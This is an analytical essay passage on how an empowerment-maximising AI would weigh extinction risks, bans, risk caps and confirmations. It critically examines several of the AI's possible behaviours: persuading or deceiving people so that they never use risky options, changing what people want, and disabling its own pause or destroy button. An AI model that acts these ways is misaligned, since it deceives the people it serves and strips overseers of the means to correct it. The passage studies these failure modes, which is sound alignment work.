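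Designers could leave out everyone the AI can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas note that other philosophers have found problems with a common version of that idea, but it still looks like a tolerable fix for a rule that only has to guide an AI on Earth.

Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity that is weaker for extinction than for ordinary deaths. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Somebody redesigns it so that a win usually saves 10,000, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. That seems a clear improvement. After 1,000 such redesigns, a win usually saves 10^1,003 lives, and one win in a hundred saves nobody. In some series like this, a timid rule has to reject a step, even though each step loses at most one life. If each step instead left one fewer human alive in the bad outcome, it would be natural to refuse the step that left too few survivors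 to rebuild.

### What recklessness costs

Beckstead and Thomas don't find reckless rules any easier to accept. One problem is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so such rules rank it above every prize it could pay, and a player following such a rule would give back any prize they won for another turn.

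Infinite prizes make the problem worse. If a large enough finite prize always makes up for a tiny probability, then any chance of an infinite prize outweighs every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible and must choose between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and might never become certain enough to stop. An AI that maximised an undiscounted total would already have this problem, because any chance that humanity survives forever makes the expected total infinite. Discounting later years solves the problem for an endless future whose yearly value stays fixed, but not for prizes that can grow without limit within a single year.

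Designers who couldn't decide between rules might try to average them. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under standard assumptions, giving any positive weight to a reckless rule makes the average reckless. Suppose an AI gives 99% of the weight to an inequality-averse score and 1% to the simple total, with both scores set to 1 for today's world. A project that multiplied humanity's bits by 101 would then justify a 50% risk of extinction.

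### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith have revived the idea. An AI that ignored every probability below one in a million would not be reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because it would not accept a one-in-10-million chance of survival, however large the prize.

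But it would also ignore small extinction risks, which add up. A million independent projects that each carry a risk of 9 in 10 million together carry a 59% chance of extinction. The AI would count none of that risk if it assessed the projects one at a time and all of it if it assessed them as a single package, so its decision would depend on how somebody had divided the work.

Designers could tell the AI to ignore tiny chances of a prize but never tiny risks of extinction. It would still play Cowen's game, because 51% isn't a tiny probability. If it had to choose the number of rounds in advance, it would choose 20. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1.4 in a million, just above the threshold, whereas the chance of surviving 21 is 0.7 in a million. Beckstead and Thomas point out more generally that a long shot just above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

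Another problem is that the rule depends on what counts as one outcome. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of 50%, but it covers countless slightly different ways those years could go, each of which may fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair this by having the rule ignore the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. In Cowen's game, the repaired rule in effect subtracts the threshold from the chance of survival, so the AI would choose 15 rounds and survive with a probability of about 4 in 100,000. Even the repaired rule ranks saving one life with a probability just above the threshold at least as high as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

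According to *Summary*, a post about her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities wouldn't free people from worrying about the distant future, although some hope it would. She accepts that it protects people against strangers who promise astronomical rewards.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people can care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. She replaces the probability x of doing at least a certain amount better with R(x), where R is a curve that runs from 0 to 1. If R(x) = x², a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%. For a project that takes everyone from b bits to b + g or else ends humanity, the AI accepts if

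R(1 − p) × (b + g) > b

With R(x) = x², the break-even risk for one more bit on top of 20 falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. The AI also refuses Cowen's game, because playing scores 0.51² × 2, or about 0.52, while not playing scores 1. But if the prize is four Earths instead of two, playing scores 1.04 and the AI accepts. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this holds generally. Buchak's theory increases the prize the AI requires, but unless the score has a ceiling, a large enough prize will still make it accept any gamble with some chance of winning, because R(x) is above zero whenever x is, however steep the curve.

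Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that this kind of caution can even favour extinction. He gives each of four futures a value and a rough probability.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of extraordinary happiness for 10 billion people at a time | 10^19 | 1 in a million |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^13 | Nearly 99.9% |
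| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A billion years of misery for 10 billion people at a time | −10^19 | 1 in a billion |

A donation to a charity that works for a long, happy future makes extinction slightly less likely. Half of the probability it removes from extinction goes to the best future, a third to the middling one and a sixth to the worst, because the charity may help to secure a long future that isn't happy. Someone who maximises expected value should donate. But for a risk-averse person with R(x) = x^n and n above 1.5, donating is worse than doing nothing, and supporting a charity that works for a quiet and painless end to humanity is better than either. When n is 1.5, a small change in the probability of the worst future counts about 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the probability of the best. This is only mild risk aversion, like that of a birdwatcher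 who would rather see 35 new species for certain than have a 50% chance of seeing 100.

Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to donors who aren't averse to risk. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but their leader can't consult them. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone whose choice could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. An AI acting for all of humanity would be in the leader's position.

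Pettigrew's argument for extinction depends on some future scoring below extinction. Under the simple total none does, because nobody can have fewer than 0 bits. Moving probability from any other future to extinction can then only lower the score or leave it unchanged, whatever the shape of R. The same aversion to risk that favours extinction in Pettigrew's example makes this AI more protective of human survival. This works because the total, with its floor at zero, does not count misery at all. If designers gave negative scores to people with very few options, as a critical level above zero does, Pettigrew's problem would come back.

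### Capping the total risk

Designers could instead have the AI maximise the simple total, but only among plans that keep the risk of extinction below a fixed cap. With a cap of 1%, the AI would refuse Cowen's game no matter how many Earths it could win, but could still accept projects with smaller risks.

No benefit, however large, would persuade the AI to cross the cap by letting the risk rise from 0.99% to 1.01%. Beckstead and Thomas criticise the same kind of abrupt cutoff in rules that ignore tiny probabilities. Below the cap, the AI takes risks as willingly as any other AI that uses the simple total.

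If the cap applies to each project separately, enough permitted projects will still end humanity. A yearly cap only slows this down, since a 0.1% risk of extinction each year compounds to 63% over a thousand years. A single cap for all time limits the total risk, but the AI freezes once it has used up its allowance, and an early project of modest value may use up the allowance that a better one would have needed later.

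The designers must also decide whether to count dangers that the AI didn't create. If they do, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the total passes a 1% limit within 11 years whatever the AI does, so no plan qualifies. If they count only the risk that the AI adds, it can't take a one-off 2% risk to remove that hazard forever. They could subtract the risk that the AI removes from the risk it adds, but then an AI that prevented a pandemic could gamble for more power and still stay within the limit.

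Caps can also make an AI abandon its own plans. Suppose a project carries a 1.5% risk, which the cap forbids. A plan to toss a coin and go ahead only on heads carries a 0.75% risk, which the cap permits. But if the coin lands heads, the risk is 1.5% again and the AI has to stop. A bounded score avoids both the cliff and the coin problem because the AI still maximises an expected score. The bounded score also limits the total risk from gambles for more power, so it is the better of the two if the designers can accept an AI that grows more cautious over time.

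### Requiring that power not fall

Heitzig and Potham suggest another use for their measure of long-term power. An AI could help its user with whatever the user wants, as long as its actions didn't make humanity's long-term power fall below a set level. In one version, the AI compares an action's expected result with a future in which everyone keeps exactly today's power forever. With ξ, η and ρ at 1, an action passes if

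expected discounted sum of shortfalls ≤ today's sum of shortfalls / (1 − γ)

where γ is the AI's discount factor. For a project that immediately gives everyone a permanent extra bit or ends humanity, 1 − γ cancels out. The condition is then the one under which an AI maximising the same measure would accept the project, so the break-even risk is again about 5 in 10 million. The constraint is weaker in one respect. If a safer version of the project existed, a maximiser would choose it. The constrained AI could choose the riskier version because its user preferred it, since both versions pass.

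In a dangerous world the constraint is far too strict. Suppose humanity faces a background hazard of 0.1% a year and the AI discounts later years by 1%. On average, humanity is then extinct for about 9% of the discounted future, so the average shortfall is about 700 million, while the constraint allows only today's 7,629. Doing nothing would fail the test, and so would a project that cut the hazard by 90%. Even an action that gave everyone unlimited power would pass only if the remaining hazard were below about one in 100 million a year. Heitzig and Potham warn that constraints like this may be impossible to satisfy.

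The designers could compare each action with the expected result of doing nothing instead of with constant power. Doing nothing would then always pass, and so would a project that made humanity safer at a small enough one-off risk. But the AI would again be weighing one risk against another, and it would accept one-off risks up to the same break-even level as the maximiser.

### Choosing softly

Heitzig and Potham recommend soft maximisation, which is a sensible guard against flaws in their measure of power. But it changes only how often the AI acts on its ranking, so it does not correct a ranking that is reckless or timid.

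An AI that chooses each option with a probability proportional to the fifth power of its expected total (β = 5 in the paper's experiment) would play Cowen's game about 52% of the time. After 20 offers, humanity's chance of survival would be about one in 380. That is much better than the 1.4 in a million under strict maximisation, but only because the AI often fails to choose the option it ranks highest. It would also accept a worse version of the game, with a 49% chance of a second Earth and a 51% chance of extinction, about 47% of the time. Raising β would make that mistake rarer, but it would also make the AI more likely to accept each offer of the original game.

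## Would an AI following such a rule block risky projects?

An AI that tries to keep people's options open would usually block risky projects. A ban removes an option, but if a person can attain about a million goals and all of them count equally, losing one makes almost no difference. Under the simple total, an extinction risk of 7 in 100 million is then enough to justify a ban. That threshold rises to nearly 1% if the project serves a tenth of everything people might want. The AI may also be able to stop a project without removing any options, by making sure that nobody chooses it.

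### Having an option and using it

Salge and Polani describe an agent that prefers to stand near the edge of a cliff, because being able to jump off gives it one more possible outcome. But it doesn't jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back up, since it would have fewer options at the bottom. To behave this way, it needs an accurate model of what happens when it steps off. If its movements are unreliable, it stays a little way back from the edge to avoid falling by accident.

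The same reasoning applies to a project that humanity could launch but never undo. Suppose each person can reach 2^20 outcomes without the project and 2^21 different ones after it. Before the launch, an AI with a long enough horizon counts both sets, which gives each person 3 × 2^20 outcomes, or 21.58 bits. A perfectly safe launch lowers this to 21 bits, because it rules out the outcomes without the project. A ban lowers it to 20 bits. The score is therefore highest if people can always launch the project but never do. (This calculation assumes that each person could bring about the launch, so it overcounts shared control, as in the lamp example.) Charlie Steiner complained that such an AI would want him to pile up resources and never spend them, and his complaint applies here to humanity as a whole.

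The AI can't create that world with a ban, because an effective ban removes the option. Persuasion leaves the option in place, and channel capacity depends on what people could do, so it doesn't fall when the AI talks someone out of ever launching the project. Cannell expects an AI that empowers people to try persuasion early on, and describes using "some clever words to influence humans" as low-hanging fruit. He thinks the resulting changes would probably be in people's long-term interest.

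Persuasion can also include deception. In a 2025 example from Heitzig and Potham, two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a three in four chance of attaining their goal. If only one does, that person has a one in three chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a one in six chance. With accurate beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other doesn't. A robot can raise its score by making each believe the other won't cooperate, because both then cooperate. Two companies deciding whether to launch a dangerous product could be in a similar position. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between how people expect each other to behave and how they do behave.

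### What a ban costs

Suppose each person can attain 2^20 equally counted goals, and a ban takes one of them away. Each person loses

log2(2^20) − log2(2^20 − 1) ≈ 1 / (2^20 × ln 2) ≈ 1.4 millionths of a bit

Let p be the extra probability of extinction if the AI leaves the option open. With N people, the simple total favours the ban if

N × (20 − 0.0000014) > (1 − p) × N × 20

which means that p is above 0.0000014 / 20, or about 7 in 100 million. As in the earlier examples, this assumes that both effects are immediate and permanent.

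The number of people who lose the option also matters. If only one person could have launched the project, the ban removes 1.4 millionths of a bit out of 160 billion bits, so an extinction risk of 9 in a billion billion is enough to justify it. The AI would therefore stop a single inventor at a lower risk than it would require before taking away something that everyone can do.

The inequality-averse total is stricter. With its three parameters set to 1, losing one goal raises a person's shortfall by about 2^(−40), while death raises it by almost 1. An extinction risk of about one in a trillion is therefore enough to justify a ban that takes one goal from everyone.

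Most important projects affect more than one goal. The table shows the extinction risk above which the AI would impose a ban, depending on how many of each person's goals the ban removes.

| Share of each person's goals that the ban removes | Simple total | Inequality-averse total |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 7 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.1% | 7 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1% | 0.07% | 1 in 100 million |
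| 10% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 5% | 1 in a million |

(The last row gives 5% instead of the usual 4.8% because the 20 bits here already include the options that the project provides.)

The designers can move a project from one row to another by changing how they list goals. "Launch the project" might be one goal, or it might be a thousand goals that differ only in the date and place of the launch. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as one goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. If the model represented medicine in detail and art crudely, banning a drug would count as a much larger loss of empowerment than banning a style of painting.

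### Weighting goals by what people want

Counting every goal equally seems wrong for most real projects. A cure for ageing matters more to people than the option of arranging pebbles in a particular pattern. The designers could give each goal a weight, and the first column of the table would then show the share of the total weight that a ban removes. If a cure for ageing had 10% of the weight, the AI would ban the project only above an extinction risk of 0.8%, about 100,000 times the limit when a ban removes one goal in a million.

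Weights don't always make such a difference. In a 2025 example about dividing resources between two people, Heitzig and Potham first gave very specific goals less weight than general ones, then more. The robot divided the resources equally in both cases. But a ban affects particular goals, so the loss it causes depends directly on the weight of those goals.

If the designers choose the weights by importance, the AI protects the options that its designers value. If the AI learns the weights from people's behaviour, it needs a model of what people want, which the empowerment approach was supposed to make unnecessary. Heitzig and Potham accept such a model as a possible middle ground. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals and update its beliefs over time, and the designers could place it anywhere between "a purely empowering agent and a pure assistant".

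A model of what people want also changes how likely the AI thinks they are to use a dangerous option. Without one, Heitzig and Potham's robot predicts people's behaviour by averaging over all their possible goals. Their axioms require every state of the world, including one in which everyone is dead, to satisfy at least one possible goal. Suppose everyone's death is one of 2^20 equally likely goals, and everybody has a device that could bring it about. The AI would expect about 7,600 of the 8 billion people to want to use it. It would always ban the device, and it could never recognise a world where people have a dangerous option but reliably don't use it.

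An AI that learned what people want could see that almost nobody wants extinction, so it could allow more risky projects. But it would then have a reason to change what people want. If the AI's model treats goals as uniformly random, talking someone out of a goal doesn't affect its predictions. Once the model includes people's actual goals, making them less interested in a risky project lowers the predicted risk without removing an option. I think this is a serious drawback, because people would formally keep their options while the AI influenced which ones they chose.

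### Harmful tools, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham worked out how their robot would behave in several small models, each with one person. They prove results about confirming orders, making commitments and keeping off-switches enabled. Their claims about harmful tools are mostly conjectures. Nobody has tested any of these behaviours at the scale of a society.

The coma pill is the closest example to a ban. The robot should withhold it unless the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Heitzig and Potham set that chance directly. If the robot instead assumed that the person was equally likely to have any of about 100 goals, including being in a coma, it would estimate the chance at about 1% and never hand over the pill. In 2026, they listed the general claim about self-harm among the behaviours they expect but haven't analysed formally.

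They also conjecture that the robot would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality. That doesn't follow in every case. If Ana and Ben each have 20 bits, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1, a tool that might kill Ben raises the expected shortfall by as much as one that is equally likely to kill Ana. The number of victims matters more. The robot will hand over a weapon that could kill a thousand people only if it is about a thousand times less likely to be used than one that could kill a single person.

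In the confirmation example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot chooses how many times the person must give the same answer before it acts. If the answers disagree, they start again. Each step of waiting reduces the value of success by 1%. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot should ask for confirmation once, which corrects their earlier figure of twice. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 89.1% with no confirmation, 96.4% with one and 95.8% with two.

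One confirmation reduces the chance of the wrong action from 10% to 1.2%, which may be low enough for ordinary tasks but is far too high for a project that could end humanity. If the errors are independent, the person would have to give the same order seven times to bring the chance of an accidental launch below one in a million. Asking repeatedly wouldn't prevent the launch if the person had thought about it and wanted it. The model doesn't show whether the robot would obey such a person, because in it the robot can't refuse and neither A nor B is disastrous.

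Heitzig and Potham also prove that committing to its plan in advance is at least as good for the robot as not committing, if the person is perfectly rational and doesn't care about the commitment itself. People can then take the robot's behaviour into account. If this carried over to a whole society, an AI would have a reason to announce, before anyone spent ten years on a project, which projects it would block.

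Switching off the AI may itself be a risky project, so the off switches matter. In the model, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and it expects the person to press each with some fixed probability per step. For most settings, it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button because only the pause is temporary.

In the numerical case, the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. The pause button adds one goal in either situation. If the robot expects to be paused for a fraction p of the time, the person's average shortfall is

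(1 − p)/101 + p/91

compared with 1/100 if the robot disables both buttons. The pause button is therefore worth having if p is below about 1/11. The proof treats 100 and 90 as numbers of goals, although the paper labels them as bits. If they really were bits, and the button added one bit, the limit would be about one in 1,000.

The robot is much less tolerant of the destroy button. In the 2025 version of the model, suppose there is a 1% chance per step that the person pauses the robot. If the chance of destruction is also 1% per step, the robot never enables the destroy button. If that chance is 0.1%, the robot enables the button only if the person could still attain at least 92 goals without it.

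An AI that helps protect humanity would have more reason to disable its own pause button. Suppose it believes that being paused would add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and the button counts as one of each person's million goals. Under the simple total, the AI would leave the button enabled only if the chance of anyone pressing it were below 7%. Under the inequality-averse total, that chance would have to be below one in a million. If the AI overestimated how much people needed it, it would disable the button they could use to correct that mistake.

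Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small probability that it will break down, or that it will become corrupted and start working against human power. The risk of breakdown should discourage it from making people dependent on it, and the risk of corruption should make an off switch more valuable. They don't calculate how large the probability would have to be for the robot to leave a destroy button enabled.

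### One person's fatal choice and a risk to everyone

In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the commenter JenniferRM asks how an AI that maximises her empowerment would react if she lived another 500 full years and then decided to die. Cannell replies that an AI devoted only to her would not want her to give up, but that by then it might have made her so powerful that its wishes no longer mattered.

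JenniferRM objects that if she has to overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she might reasonably want, the design has failed. Another commenter adds less extreme cases, such as tourists who take a submarine deep underwater and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. People sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision even though it leaves them with fewer options.

Cannell thinks preventing suicide counts in favour of his proposal. He imagines Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and would probably still choose to have it reversed. This is a good argument for helping people whose wish to die comes from illness or suffering that someone could relieve, but it doesn't answer JenniferRM's case, in which her judgement is unimpaired.

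Cannell's remark that an AI devoted to all of humanity might tolerate some suicides is right about the size of the loss. A shared one-in-a-million risk of extinction lowers total empowerment 8,000 times as much as one death does. An AI with limited resources would therefore put much more effort into stopping a slightly dangerous project than into stopping one person's fatal choice.

Even if one person's death would reduce the simple total only slightly, an AI that strictly maximises that total might still prevent it. Having the option of dying adds 1.4 millionths of a bit to the person's empowerment, while death removes 20 bits. If the AI could prevent the death without reducing anyone else's empowerment, it would do so whenever the chance of death was above 7 in 100 million, the same limit as for everyone together. It would allow the choice only if prevention reduced the total elsewhere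 by more than 20 bits, or if the AI didn't always choose the best action.

An AI that maximises softly would be almost indifferent to one death, but might also be too indifferent to extinction. The table shows how often such an AI would block a project rather than allow it, if it used the setting from Heitzig and Potham's experiment (β = 5) and a ban had practically no downside.

| Extinction risk if the AI allows the project | Simple total | Inequality-averse total |
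|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 51% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Under the simple total, the AI would block a project with a 1% risk of ending humanity only slightly more than half the time. Even a 97% chance of blocking would be unreliable if the AI reconsidered every day, because it would lift the ban after about 37 days on average.

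Consent is a good reason to treat one person's choice differently from a shared risk, but an empowerment total would give the same score to a risk that everyone had agreed to and one that a single company had imposed. JenniferRM can consent to her own death, but nobody can consent to extinction on behalf of 8 billion others. A commenter on Cannell's essay proposes that an AI should offer people help they can accept or decline, and never act on them without their permission. A rule based on consent could let JenniferRM decide about her own life and still stop a company from risking everyone else's.

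### Errors in the AI's estimate of the risk

All these limits assume that the AI knows the risk. An error of one in a million in its estimate hardly matters under a rule that allows a 4.8% risk. But the same error is about 15 times the simple total's limit for a ban that removes one goal, and a million times the inequality-averse total's limit.

No experiment could make the estimates precise enough. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 7 in 100 million, researchers would need more than 40 million independent trials without a failure, and a single failure would end humanity. They would have to reason about how the project works instead, and that reasoning could be wrong. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, and a mistake meant a 10% risk of extinction, that would add 1 in 10 million to the estimate. This is more than the 7 in 100 million above, so the AI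 would ban the project even if it had calculated no other risk.

A ban can also be dangerous, for example if it prevents a vaccine or starts a conflict. As with the irrigation scheme, the AI may not know which choice is riskier.

Unfamiliar technology is at a further disadvantage. Salge and Polani point out that empowerment falls in the same way whether an outcome is unpredictable or the agent hasn't learned to predict it. Someone choosing between four doors has 2 bits of empowerment if the AI knows where each door leads, but fewer if it doesn't. An AI that doesn't understand a new technology may therefore undervalue the options it offers, as well as being unsure of its dangers. Salge and Polani expect such agents to avoid complex new situations at first. A ban could prolong this, because the AI would have fewer chances to learn how the technology works if people weren't using it.

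Errors that understate a project's risk are more dangerous. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "wishful thinking", a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of how people behave. An AI might learn to predict that nobody would misuse a project because that prediction lets it count the extra options without counting the risk.

Even unbiased errors would let some dangerous projects through. Suppose 1,000 projects each carry a one-in-a-million risk, and the AI's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the limit is 7 in 100 million, the AI should ban all of them, but it would underestimate the risk of about 120 by enough to allow them.

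Cannell isn't very worried about approximation errors. He argues that designers are less likely to use a bad approximation, and that a bad one would handicap a selfish AI just as much as an altruistic one. That may be true of errors that make an AI noticeably worse at its work. But an AI could misjudge a one-in-a-million risk and still perform well on every task its designers tested.
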